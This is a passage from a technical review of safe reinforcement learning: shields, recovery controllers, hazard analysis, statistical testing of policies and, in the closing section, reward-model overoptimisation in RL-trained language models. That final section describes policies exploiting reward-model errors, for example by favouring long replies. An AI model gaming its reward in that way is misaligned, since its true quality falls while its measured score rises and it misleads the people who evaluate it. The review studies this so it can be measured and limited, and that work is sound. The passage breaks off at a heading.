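The condition holds in the learned model, which may be wrong. Kaypak and colleagues proved that it also holds in reality if the model satisfies it by a margin of at least L(ε₁ + ε₂). Here ε₁ is the error in the predicted average next state, ε₂ is the amount by which the model understates the spread around it, and L limits how sharply h changes between nearby states. Choosing the margin requires knowing how large the two errors are. With L = 1, the value they use, and errors of 0.01 and 0.005, the required margin is 0.015.

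The method had no unsafe runs in tests on two simulated driving tasks with three kinds of vehicle, using five trained policies and 200 test runs per policy in each case. Constrained Policy Optimization was safe in 94.7% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, and a Lagrangian method in 84.8% to 100%. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. In an example with a simulated car, the tightest bound on the chance of leaving the safe set was close to zero over the next 25 steps, or half a second. Over 40 or 50 steps, the bound rose whenever the car came near an obstacle, and a full run lasted 1,000 steps.

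### Shields built from a logical specification

A shield identifies in advance which actions can lead to trouble later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach for reinforcement learning. In the paper, a program builds the shield from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the tank never overflows" or "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The abstraction is a simplified model with finitely many states. It doesn't need probabilities, but it has to include everything the real environment might do.

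In one of their examples, the policy controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. The valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The program treats this as a game between the system, which picks the actions, and the environment, which may behave in any way that the abstraction allows:

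1. It pairs each state of the abstraction with a record of how the run stands under the specification, and marks every pair that breaks the specification as lost. The tank game has 602 such pairs.
2. It also marks as lost any pair from which the environment can force the system into a lost one, and repeats this until it finds no more.
3. In each remaining pair, it permits exactly those actions that cannot lead to a lost one.

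The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full inflow could add 6 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield always leaves at least one action available, enforces the specification, and blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could make it end in a violation. If a leak drained 3 litres per second, the tank's behaviour would be outside the abstraction and the guarantee would no longer apply.

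The abstraction only has to include the possibility that stepping onto the ledge leads to a fall. The shield then blocks the step whatever the fall rate, as a mask does. Unlike a hand-written mask, the shield would also block an earlier action that left the ledge as the only way forward, such as driving down a slope too steep to climb back up.

### Blocking an action or replacing it

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. A preemptive shield comes before the policy and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield comes after the policy, passes safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones.

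Blocking unsafe actions turns the task into a new MDP without them. Convergence proofs for learning algorithms in ordinary MDPs therefore still hold, provided that the policy's input includes the shield's internal state. The policy never tries an unsafe action during training, so no training time is wasted on one.

Replacement also works with a policy that nobody can retrain. If designers use it during training, they have to decide what reward to assign to the unsafe action the policy proposed. A penalty teaches the policy to avoid that action but doesn't guarantee that it will. If they instead assign the reward of the safe action that the shield substituted, the policy may learn to propose the unsafe action every time. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. If it fails, a policy trained with substituted rewards may be more dangerous than one trained without a shield.

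The policy can also rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. In a grid world where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, only the version that ranked three actions and had no penalty found the best path. In a driving simulation, the policy without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield that enforced rules about when a submarine should surface made no difference to the score.

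These experiments are good evidence that a shield need not slow learning. They don't test model mismatch, because the shields in the grid worlds, for example, used exact descriptions of the environment.

### When some risk is acceptable

A shield of this kind blocks every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely the harm is. On a site where every route has some chance of a fall, the robot might have to stay parked. Designers may prefer to limit the probability of harm, but that limit is harder to enforce one action at a time.

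A shield that compares each action only with the alternatives in the same state can be too permissive or too strict. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a three-step example. The last step has an unavoidable 10% chance of harm. Each of the two earlier steps offers a safe action and one with a 10% chance of harm. Taking one of these risks brings the total to 19%, and taking both brings it to 27.1%. If the limit is 20%, a good shield would allow one risk but not both. The δ-shield, an earlier kind, compares each action with the safest one in the same state. This comparison gives the same result for both risky actions, so the δ-shield allows both or neither.

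Keeping a record of the earlier steps solves that problem, but not the general one. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to site A or site B, and each site has one safe action and one that is certain to cause harm. If the limit on the probability of harm is 50%, a policy may choose the harmful action at one site but not at both. When the policy chooses the harmful action at A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at B. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with a policy that is within the limit. If it allows the harmful action at both sites, a policy that would choose it at either site is certain to cause harm. Heck and colleagues used this example to prove that no shield can both enforce a limit strictly between 0 and 1 and leave every safe policy unchanged.

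One compromise is to use a shield that is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. One way to build such a shield is to add choices from recorded runs, one at a time, as long as the worst permitted policy stays within the safety limit. In a simulated drone delivery task, a policy that ignored safety had a 24% chance of a crash, above the limit of 20%.

| Shield | Chance of a crash | Share of the policy's choices allowed |
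|---|---|---|
| Blocks all avoidable risk | 0% | 21% |
| δ-shield | 24% | 100% |
| Built from recorded runs | 20% | 66% |

These shields need the exact transition probabilities, so a wrong fall rate makes them fail in the same way as a limit on expected cost.

### Shields built from samples

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that the probabilities are known. They sample each action in each state many times and use the Clopper–Pearson method to compute an interval for the probability of each next state. If each interval has a chance of at most τ of being wrong and the task has m possible transitions, all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1 − mτ. Together, these intervals form the uncertainty set of a robust MDP.

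The shield then manages a violation budget. At the start of a run, the budget y equals the accepted probability of harm. At each step, the policy chooses an action a and also assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state. The shield permits the choice if

E[max over P in U of Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)] ≤ y,

where U is the uncertainty set and the expectation is over any randomness in the policy's choice. A state in which the harm has occurred has to receive a budget of 1. Every other state has to receive at least the worst-case probability of harm that would remain if the policy acted as safely as possible from there. The expected budget therefore never grows, and the chance of harm over the whole run stays within the original budget.

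The budget also avoids the coin toss problem. Before the toss, the policy can assign a budget of 1 to site A and 0 to site B, for an average of 0.5. The shield then allows the harmful action at A but blocks it at B. This doesn't contradict the proof by Heck and colleagues, because their shields receive only the policy's choice of action, not a plan for dividing the risk.

Suppose the ledge robot has a 2% risk budget for falls, the long route carries no risk, and the robot needs no more of the budget after crossing without a fall. If the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the fall rate is p, the robot may take the ledge on at most a fraction 0.02/p of crossings. The table compares this limit with the one set by a shield that treats the observed fall rate as exact, when the true rate is 5%.

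| Ledge trips sampled | Falls | Interval | Ledge share, robust | Real falls | Ledge share, observed rate | Real falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0–30.8% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 100% | 5% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.6–11.3% | 17.7% | 0.9% | 40% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7–6.5% | 31% | 1.5% | 40% | 2% |

If none of ten trips ends in a fall, the observed fall rate is zero and the ordinary shield does nothing. With 100 trips, there is still a 12% chance of seeing two falls or fewer, in which case the ordinary shield would allow the ledge on every crossing. After two falls in 100 trips, the robust shield would allow it on at most 28% of crossings.

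### What the robust shield guarantees

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy the shield permits keeps the chance of harm within the limit in the real environment, both during and after training. They also proved that the shield always leaves the policy some permitted way to continue.

A shield could be sound simply by forbidding almost everything, so they also limited how much return it can cost. Suppose that the total return never exceeds B in size and that the shield uses exact worst-case risks for its model. The best permitted policy then falls short of the best safe policy by at most

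2B · ηH / (κ + ηH).

Here η is the largest total variation distance between the true model and any model in the set. H is an upper bound on the expected number of steps before the run either violates the specification or becomes permanently safe. κ is the amount by which the safest policy exceeds the required safety level. With B = 10, H = 20 and κ = 0.1, the possible loss is 3.3 when η is 0.001 and 0.4 when η is 0.0001. As the number of samples grows, the intervals shrink and the possible loss tends to zero.

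This second guarantee is more informative about the long run than about any particular shield. The paper's general formula for H gives very large values, such as 100 billion steps for a task with ten states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1. A version of the guarantee for discounted returns avoids H but still needs a small η and some safety margin. Both versions also assume that the shield's simplified states, together with the actions taken, determine the full state of the environment.

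No amount of data can prove that a transition never occurs. If a robot passes a point on the long route N times without falling, the upper end of the confidence interval for the probability of a fall there approaches zero as N grows but never reaches it. The usual workaround is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. With an assumed minimum of 1%, 368 passes without a fall rule out a fall there at 95% confidence. But if the true chance of a fall is 0.1%, the assumption is false and the shield treats a fall as impossible at a dangerous spot. Alternatively, the designers can specify in advance which transitions are possible, but they must then know where every ledge is.

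### Robust shields in practice

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on two versions of each of three simulated tasks: managing a media buffer, crossing a grid with bombs, and collecting coins in Pac-Man while avoiding a ghost. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state and set the overall confidence at 95%. They built one robust shield using advance knowledge of which transitions were possible, and another assuming only a minimum transition probability. For comparison, they built one shield from the true probabilities and another from the observed frequencies.

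The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the researchers could build them. With few samples, they sometimes couldn't, as in a slippery version of Pac-Man where the intervals were so wide that no policy met the requirement in the worst case. Policies under the shield based on observed frequencies often earned a high return, but with small and moderate samples they frequently missed the required level, for example in ordinary Pac-Man, where the policy had to avoid the ghost in 95% of runs. With more samples, the robust shields became less restrictive, and returns approached those under the shield with the true probabilities.

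Each evaluation used only 15 runs, repeated with three random seeds, which is too few to test a 95% requirement precisely. The proof is therefore stronger evidence for the robust shields than the tests. But the tests show how badly a shield can perform when it ignores sampling error.

The amount of data required is a serious obstacle outside simulation. The Pac-Man shield ignores the coins, which have up to 2²⁸ arrangements, and tracks only the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost. This still leaves 4,624 states. At 20,000 samples per state, each action would need more than 90 million samples.

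If the samples come from a simulator, the intervals account for the error from having too few samples, but not for the difference between the simulator and reality. Forbidding the ledge outright avoids this problem, but also rules out crossings that might have been safe enough.

### Recovery controllers

SOOPER's fallback policy is a recovery controller that takes over while the system can still recover and keeps expected cost within a limit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use a recovery controller to keep the system out of unsafe states altogether, with high probability.

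Their method needs a backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the backup controller is running. For the robot driving towards the edge, the backup controller could be full braking, and the invariant set could be all positions where the robot stands still on firm ground. Before each step, the method predicts what would happen if the policy acted once and the backup controller then took over. The policy may act only if, with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the system would return to the invariant set within N steps without passing through an unsafe state. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

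This lets the system spend most of its time outside the invariant set, as long as it can get back. It also makes verification easier, because engineers only have to analyse the backup controller, which may be a simple linear formula, not the neural network.

The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty range with each prediction. If the ranges are accurate, the chance of reaching an unsafe state during a run of T steps is at most Tε. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, that chance is at most 10%. The proof also assumes smooth dynamics and prediction errors that stay close to a normal distribution.

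At the end of training, the shielded policies were safe in all test runs on all ten simulated tasks. Early in training they were not always safe, because the model had too little data and its ranges were inaccurate. A designer who wants safe training on a real machine therefore needs a good model before starting the method. The comparison with Constrained Policy Optimization, which was safe in 90% to 100% of runs, favors the shield because the other method had no backup controller.

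The one-legged Hopper shows that a restriction can be safe but nearly useless. The designers could verify only a small invariant set around a balanced, upright position. The backup controller overrode the learned policy at all 1,000 steps, so the robot never fell, but it earned only the bonus for staying upright and nothing for moving forward.

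## Finding hazards and testing a policy before deployment

Masks, shields and cost limits protect only against dangers that somebody has identified. Before deployment, designers therefore need to search the system for hazards they have missed and gather evidence of how often the trained policy causes harm. For the ledge robot, that evidence can't come from the simulator, because the simulator's fall rate is wrong.

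### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. Older methods mostly look for parts that might break. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, so it also covers accidents in which every part works as intended. For example, the robot's wheels, sensors and network may all be working correctly when it goes over the ledge.

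Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps:

1. Identify the losses, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system, which encloses what the designers can control.
2. Draw a diagram of the controllers and the processes they control, with commands running down and feedback running up.
3. For each command, find the contexts in which giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would lead to a hazard.
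4. Work out what could cause each of these unsafe actions, such as missing feedback, and write requirements that prevent it.

A full description of an unsafe action names the controller, the command, the type of error, the context and the hazard. For example, the policy gives a forward command when the robot is closer to the edge than its stopping distance, which puts a wheel over the edge. The type of error here is giving a command that should not be given in that context.

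Controllers can be people or machines. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a reinforcement learning system for insulin pumps, in which both the learning agent and the pump are controllers. One unsafe action is the pump failing to release the required insulin at a given time. Across this and two other case studies, they also found causes in the development process, such as a missing feedback loop between the people who collect data and those who train the model. Retraining or wider use can change what a system does faster than people update its safeguards. Conventional STPA rarely covers this because it is usually applied to machines with fixed capabilities.

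### The forest drone

A control diagram of a conventional drone has separate boxes for perception, route planning and motor control, and an analyst can examine each one. With a learned policy, a single network does all three. RL-STPA, an adaptation of STPA by Senczyszyn and colleagues, therefore divides the mission into phases rather than dividing the controller. The developers train the policy on the whole mission but test it on each phase separately.

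For the forest drone, the possible losses were death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone and a failed mission. The analysts derived constraints from the hazards. For example, if the drone comes within the minimum distance of 0.25 metres, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision. They divided the mission into take-off and open flight, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They listed four unsafe actions for obstacle avoidance: the drone doesn't avoid an obstacle, swerves when there is none, turns too late, or turns with too little force to keep its distance.

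The developers disturb the simulation to find out when such actions occur. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose a grid of eight kinds of disturbance, including sensor noise, slow motors, wind and fog. With five settings of each, the grid would have 390,625 combinations. Testing can therefore only sample the possible conditions, whereas formal verification of a network is meant to prove a property for all of them.

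In the drone study, researchers varied the wind and the obstacles, with 20 flights per condition. The drone always got past a single tree in still air and in a wind of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of flights. In the windy flights they examined, the drone sometimes steered too weakly and sometimes too hard.

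Even in still air with a single tree, where no flight failed, the drone sometimes came closer than the 0.25-metre limit.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those in training. The evidence for this is thin. One failure in 20 flights is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 22%, and the drone broke its distance limit even without wind.

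They then extended the training curriculum, adding 3 million steps at each wind level after the original 20 million, and changed the reward to penalise flying too close to obstacles. They left the results of this retraining for later work, so the study doesn't show whether the changes helped. They also acknowledge that the analysis can miss rare cases and assumes an accurate simulator.

### Sudden changes in a drug dose

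*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of a redesign. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors often treat it with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The study started from a published policy trained on hospital records to recommend doses of vasopressors and intravenous fluids.

A team of two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers used a method called SHARD, instead of STPA, to examine the delivery of vasopressors. In SHARD, analysts follow information through a workflow and ask what would happen if each item were missing, unintended, early, late or incorrect. Under "incorrect", the team identified the wrong drug and the wrong dose, but also a sudden change between two consecutive doses. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure,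 and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. An analyst who checked each dose by itself could miss this hazard, because both doses might be acceptable.

The team listed 19 possible causes, from a kinked tube to a doctor who trusts a bad recommendation too readily. Five concerned the model's design or training, including input features that contain too little information about the patient. Jia and colleagues then compared the policy's recommendations with the clinicians' recorded doses for 2,160 test patients. They counted a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses as large. Under the original policy, 35% of patients had at least one large change, compared with 3% under the clinicians.

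They gave the model the change from the previous dose as an extra input, and added a term to the training loss to penalise jumps above the threshold. The number of patients with a large change fell from 756 to 170, or 8% of patients.

This is a clear reduction, but the rate is still nearly three times the clinicians'. The measure is also narrow, because only a jump between zero and the highest of the policy's five dose levels counts as large. A jump from the second-lowest level to the highest is 0.746 on the same scale, just under the threshold, so a policy could satisfy the measure and still change doses abruptly.

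The test evaluated the policy's recommendations for past patients. It did not measure whether patients would recover, and Jia and colleagues had not run a clinical trial. They designed the system as an aid for doctors. The doctor writes down a dose before seeing the policy's recommendation, then makes the final decision.

### Requirements and an independent test

Jia and colleagues present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. AMLAS is an established procedure for building safety cases for machine learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL, which has six stages. The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out.

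1. **Scoping.** The team sets safety requirements for the system. The vehicle must reach the goal with a probability of at least 60%, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle on at most 10% of missions.
2. **Requirements for the learned component.** The team translates these into requirements for the policy. Here they stay the same, because the policy has full control of the vehicle.
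3. **Data management.** Since the policy generates its own data, the team writes a training plan and a plan for internal tests instead of assembling a dataset. A separate verification team writes its own plan, which the developers don't see.
4. **Model learning.** The developers train the policy and run their internal tests.
5. **Verification.** The verification team runs its tests.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the policy within the whole system and logs any errors.

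The verification team planned 500 random trials, 250 trials that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, and model checking, in which a program computes probabilities exactly from a simplified model of the system. That model was based on 5,000 trials.

| Measure | Internal test, 1,000 trials | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal (at least 60%) | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
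| Average steps in unsafe zones (at most 20) | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle (at most 10%) | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy met every requirement except when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advised returning to stage 3 to revise the plans. A developer who looked only at results from random starts would have released the policy. Separating the teams also helps expose such failures, because developers who know the test can train for it, deliberately or not.

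A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate a little under 58%, so the internal test did not show that the policy met the first requirement. The trials near the obstacle did not show that it failed this requirement either, because a policy with a true rate of 60% would do as badly in 250 trials about one time in four. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the tests compared it with an average, so the policy could have stayed in those zones much longer on some missions.

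### Counting clean runs

Suppose the ledge robot's designers distrust the simulator and test the policy on the real site. If the policy always takes the ledge and falls on 5% of runs, it has a 0.95ⁿ chance of completing n runs without a fall. This unsafe policy would therefore pass a 20-run test about 36% of the time.

To rule out a fall rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence, the designers need 0.95ⁿ to be at most 0.05. The smallest such n is 59. Rarer accidents take more runs:

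| Fall rate to rule out | Runs needed without a fall |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The designers have to choose the number of runs in advance. If they restart the count after every fall, they will eventually get 59 clean runs in a row even if the fall rate is still 5%. On average this takes about 390 runs and 20 falls. Testing many policies also makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes. If ten policies each have a 5% fall rate, there is about a 39% chance that at least one passes the 59-run test.

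These tests also require the robot to run a policy that may be unsafe. At a fall rate of 5%, about three of 59 runs would end in a fall that destroys the robot.

### Estimating a new policy's cost from old runs

Importance weighting estimates how a new policy would perform from runs of the baseline policy. Runs that the new policy would produce more often than the baseline count for more in the average, and runs that it would produce less often count for less. The weight of a run is

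w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ),

where π is the new policy, π_b is the baseline, and the product covers every step of the run. The probability of a run also depends on the transition model, but the real transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The designers therefore don't need a simulator or an estimate of the fall rate.

Suppose each run has two steps, an outward trip and a return trip, and a fall ends the run. The baseline takes the ledge on 10% of trips and the new policy on 50%. The ratio is therefore 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a trip by the ledge and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a trip by the long route. If the true fall rate on the ledge is 5%, 40,000 runs of the baseline would on average contain the following falls.

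| What happened | Number of runs | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell on the way out | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Long route out, fell on the way back | 180 | 0.56 × 5 = 2.78 | 500 |
| Ledge out, fell on the way back | 19 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 475 |

The weighted falls add up to 1,975, or 4.94% of 40,000. This equals the new policy's true chance of a fall, although the baseline fell in only 1% of its runs.

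The calculation works well here because it uses 40,000 runs. Nearly a quarter of the estimate comes from only 19 of them. A log of 1,000 runs has a 62% chance of containing no runs like these 19, and the estimate will then tend to be too low. If the log does contain one, that run alone adds 2.5 percentage points to the estimate.

Longer runs make the problem much worse, because the weight is a product with one factor per step. If the ratio is 5 at each of 20 steps, the weight is about 95 trillion. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an example from a 20-step version of mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The returns were scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Over 100,000 runs, the weighted returns averaged 0.191, but the largest observed was about 316 and the largest possible was about 2.5 billion.

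A standard confidence bound has to allow for that possible maximum. In this example, one such bound showed only that the return was above −5.8 million, although it was already known to be at least 0. Thomas and colleagues obtained a useful lower bound of 0.154 by capping the weighted returns at a level they chose using a separate 5% of the data. Capping can lower the average but never raise it, so the lower bound remains valid.

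When estimating a safety cost, the same cap is dangerous because it makes the new policy look safer than it is. Poor coverage has the same effect, because a log with no trips along the ledge contains no falls from it to weight.

### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that uses lower confidence bounds on a policy's return to decide when a new policy may replace an old one. The user chooses the lowest acceptable return and an error probability δ. The algorithm uses one fifth of the old policy's runs to search for a promising candidate and the other four fifths for a single test of that candidate. If the lower confidence bound on the candidate's return reaches the user's minimum, the algorithm outputs the candidate. Otherwise it outputs no policy, and the old one stays in use. The chance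 that it outputs a policy whose return is below the minimum is at most δ.

The algorithm tests only one candidate because each test has up to a δ chance of error. If it tested two candidates on the same data and accepted any that passed, the chance of an error could be as high as 2δ.

This guarantee requires the exact bound, which is stricter than necessary. In 100,000 simulated trials at each sample size, using data with a long upper tail, the 95% bound was never wrong, although it allows a 5% error rate. Thomas and colleagues therefore also offer two approximate tests, a t-test and a bootstrap, which need less data but can exceed the allowed error rate. Laroche and colleagues, who developed the baseline method SPIBB, note that importance-weighted tests need no model of the MDP, so they apply even with infinitely many states, but their estimates have high variance.

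*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the same idea to harm. It uses a t-test to put an upper bound on the new policy's expected cost and releases the policy only if the bound is below the limit. This is riskier than a t-test on return because the sample may contain no rare accidents. In the two-trip example, 100 runs of the baseline have a 37% chance of containing no falls. Every weighted cost is then zero, with no spread, so the t-test gives an upper bound of zero even though the new policy falls on nearly 5% of its runs.

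Repeated updates increase the risk of accepting a bad policy. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" said that this risk stayed below 2δ after any number of rounds, k. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound to kδ, capped at 1. At δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing. The true error rate may be lower, but nobody had proved that it was.

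### Dejavu

A method from November 2026 keeps one guarantee over an unlimited number of updates. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, call it Dejavu, because it evaluates a new policy entirely on runs that the baseline has already made. Each test proceeds as follows:

1. Train a candidate in the simulator, keeping it close to the baseline, and then freeze it.
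2. Run the baseline in the real environment and compute the candidate's weighted cost for each run. Each cost is multiplied only by the ratios up to the step at which it occurs.
3. After every batch of 32 or 64 runs, compute an upper confidence bound U on the candidate's expected cost. Deploy the candidate if U + c ≤ d, where d is the cost limit and c allows for costs after the recorded part of a run.
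4. Otherwise collect another batch, until the candidate passes, looks unlikely to pass, or reaches a maximum amount of data.

An ordinary confidence bound would not remain valid under such repeated checks. Dejavu's bound works like a series of bets, and direct tests on the ledge give the simplest example. The designers start with a stake of 1 and bet that the fall rate is below 5%. Each clean run multiplies the stake by 1.026, and each fall halves it. If the fall rate is exactly 5%, the bets are fair, because 0.95 × 1.026 + 0.05 × 0.5 is about 1. In a fair game, a stake of 1 has at most a 1/20 chance of reaching 20, however long the game lasts. The designers can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 and conclude with 95% confidence that the fall rate is below 5%.

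This takes 116 runs if there are no falls, and each fall adds about 27 more. The 59-run test is the same game with the largest possible bets, so a single fall loses the whole stake. In Dejavu, the bets are on weighted costs instead of falls, and their size depends on the spread of the data.

### An error budget for unlimited updates

Dejavu divides a fixed total chance of error among its tests, because the total would grow without limit if every test had the same chance. Tangri and Calliess allow a 2.5% chance that the initial policy is unsafe and a 7.5% chance of error across all later updates. They split the 7.5% into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1, and release one share for each baseline policy.

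If each test received only its own share of the budget, later tests would soon have almost none. When a candidate passes, Dejavu therefore gives its test's allowance to the next test, which is valid because deploying a safe policy is not an error. If nearly every candidate passes, the allowance per test approaches about 4.8%. After a refusal, the next candidate can be tested on the same runs, but its test must use a reserve that Dejavu set aside before collecting those runs.

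Together, these rules keep the chance that any deployed policy ever has an expected cost above the limit to at most 10%. The proof assumes that:

- costs at each step have a known maximum;
- the product of the ratios never exceeds a known cap;
- nobody trains or chooses a candidate using real data from the current baseline;
- the initial policy is safe, or has passed a test of its own;
- runs are independent, and the real environment doesn't change.

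The guarantee does not assume an accurate simulator. A poor simulator produces candidates that are unsafe or only just safe, which the test usually rejects, so simulator error increases the amount of real data needed. That amount depends largely on the slack, the distance between the candidate's true expected cost and the limit. When random variation in the weighted costs is the main difficulty, halving the slack roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

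The cap on the weights, about 2.7 in the experiments, is a more serious weakness. It lowers the estimated chance of a fall in the two-trip example from 4.9% to 2.7%, so the policy could pass a limit of 3%. Keeping the candidate close to the baseline is meant to prevent this. A candidate that took the ledge on 15% of trips would have a largest weight of only 2.25, which is below the cap, but it would also be a much smaller change from the baseline.

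Designers can check the assumption by averaging the capped weights, because uncapped weights average exactly 1. In Tangri and Calliess's three tasks, the capped weights averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98, so the assumption did not fully hold. If the average were 0.80 at every step of the first task, then by their formula the true cost could be about 20 higher than the estimate, against a limit of 5. That is a worst case, but it means the support for the method in these tasks comes from the experimental results rather than the proof.

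### Dejavu against other methods

In the first task, a simulated running robot had to stay below a speed limit. In the second, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. In the third, an agent had to cross a frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. A second simulator, with different settings, stood in for the real environment. Tangri and Calliess deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. On the lake, for example, the success setting was 50% in training but between 30% and 40% in the second simulator. They ran each method 20 times per task.

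| Method | Real-environment steps (running, navigation, lake) | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | 9.6 million, 8.7 million, 0.8 million | Met its guarantee | Highest of the three safe methods |
| High-confidence policy improvement | 9.9 million, 9.9 million, 1 million | Safe | Hardly better than the initial policy |
| SPiDR | None | Safe | Lower than Dejavu |
| CPO | 10 million, 10 million, 1 million | Often over the limit | Highest |

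CPO trained directly in the stand-in environment, where it could learn quickly but deployed unsafe policies during training. SPiDR, which penalises disagreement between simulators, used no real data during training, but Tangri and Calliess tuned its penalty separately for each task by trying several values in the stand-in environment. The table shows SPiDR using far less real data than Dejavu, but it leaves out those trials.

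Dejavu's advantage over the older test is more convincing because both had similar amounts of data. But 9.6 million steps is about 9,600 runs of 1,000 steps each, which is manageable for software or a large fleet but not for a single robot. The baseline also has to try the actions that the new policy would take. If it never takes the ledge, Dejavu can't certify a policy that does. The designers would first need a baseline that sometimes takes the ledge and still stays within the limit.

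## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns by predicting existing text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, and from that point it is a policy in the same sense as the network that steers the forest drone.

### A conversation as a Markov decision process

The state is the conversation so far, including output from tools, such as a web search or a program the model ran. The action is the next token or, on a coarser scale, a whole reply or a tool command. The policy π(y | x) gives the probability of reply y in conversation x. The training tasks take the place of the simulator.

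When a language model only writes text, its transition model is exact, because the next state is the old text plus the new token. The developers don't know what users will write, what tools will return, or how a person would judge the result. People can't judge millions of replies, so developers collect comparisons in which a person picks the better of two replies. They train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and use its score as the reward.

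A reward model predicts a person's judgement from limited data, so it can mislead a policy in the same way as a learned model of the ledge. This report leaves aside wrong rewards but covers errors in reward models, because the person's judgement may be exactly what the designers want even when the model predicts it wrongly.

### Overoptimising a reward model

Let r(x, y) be the score that reply y to prompt x deserves, and let r̂(x, y) be the score the reward model gives it. Training favours replies with a high r̂, which may be good or may be overrated by the reward model. Favouring overrated replies is a form of model exploitation. Overoptimisation occurs when further training still raises r̂ but lowers r.

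To find that stage, researchers need far more true scores than people can supply. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a "gold-standard" reward model stand in for the people, and trained other reward models on its labels. They measured how far training had moved the policy π from the starting model π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

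KL(π‖π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))],

where the replies y come from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical. With D = √KL, the gain in true score under reinforcement learning followed

R = D(α − β log D),

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain rises, peaks at log D = α/β − 1 and then falls. By this formula, the whole gain has gone once the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Larger policies gained less from the training, but they peaked at about the same divergence and showed a similar gap between r̂ and r.

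Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons. It uses GPT-4's preferences in place of true scores, and the same formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Policies trained this way can exploit simple features such as reply length, but correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

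### How much the comparisons can support

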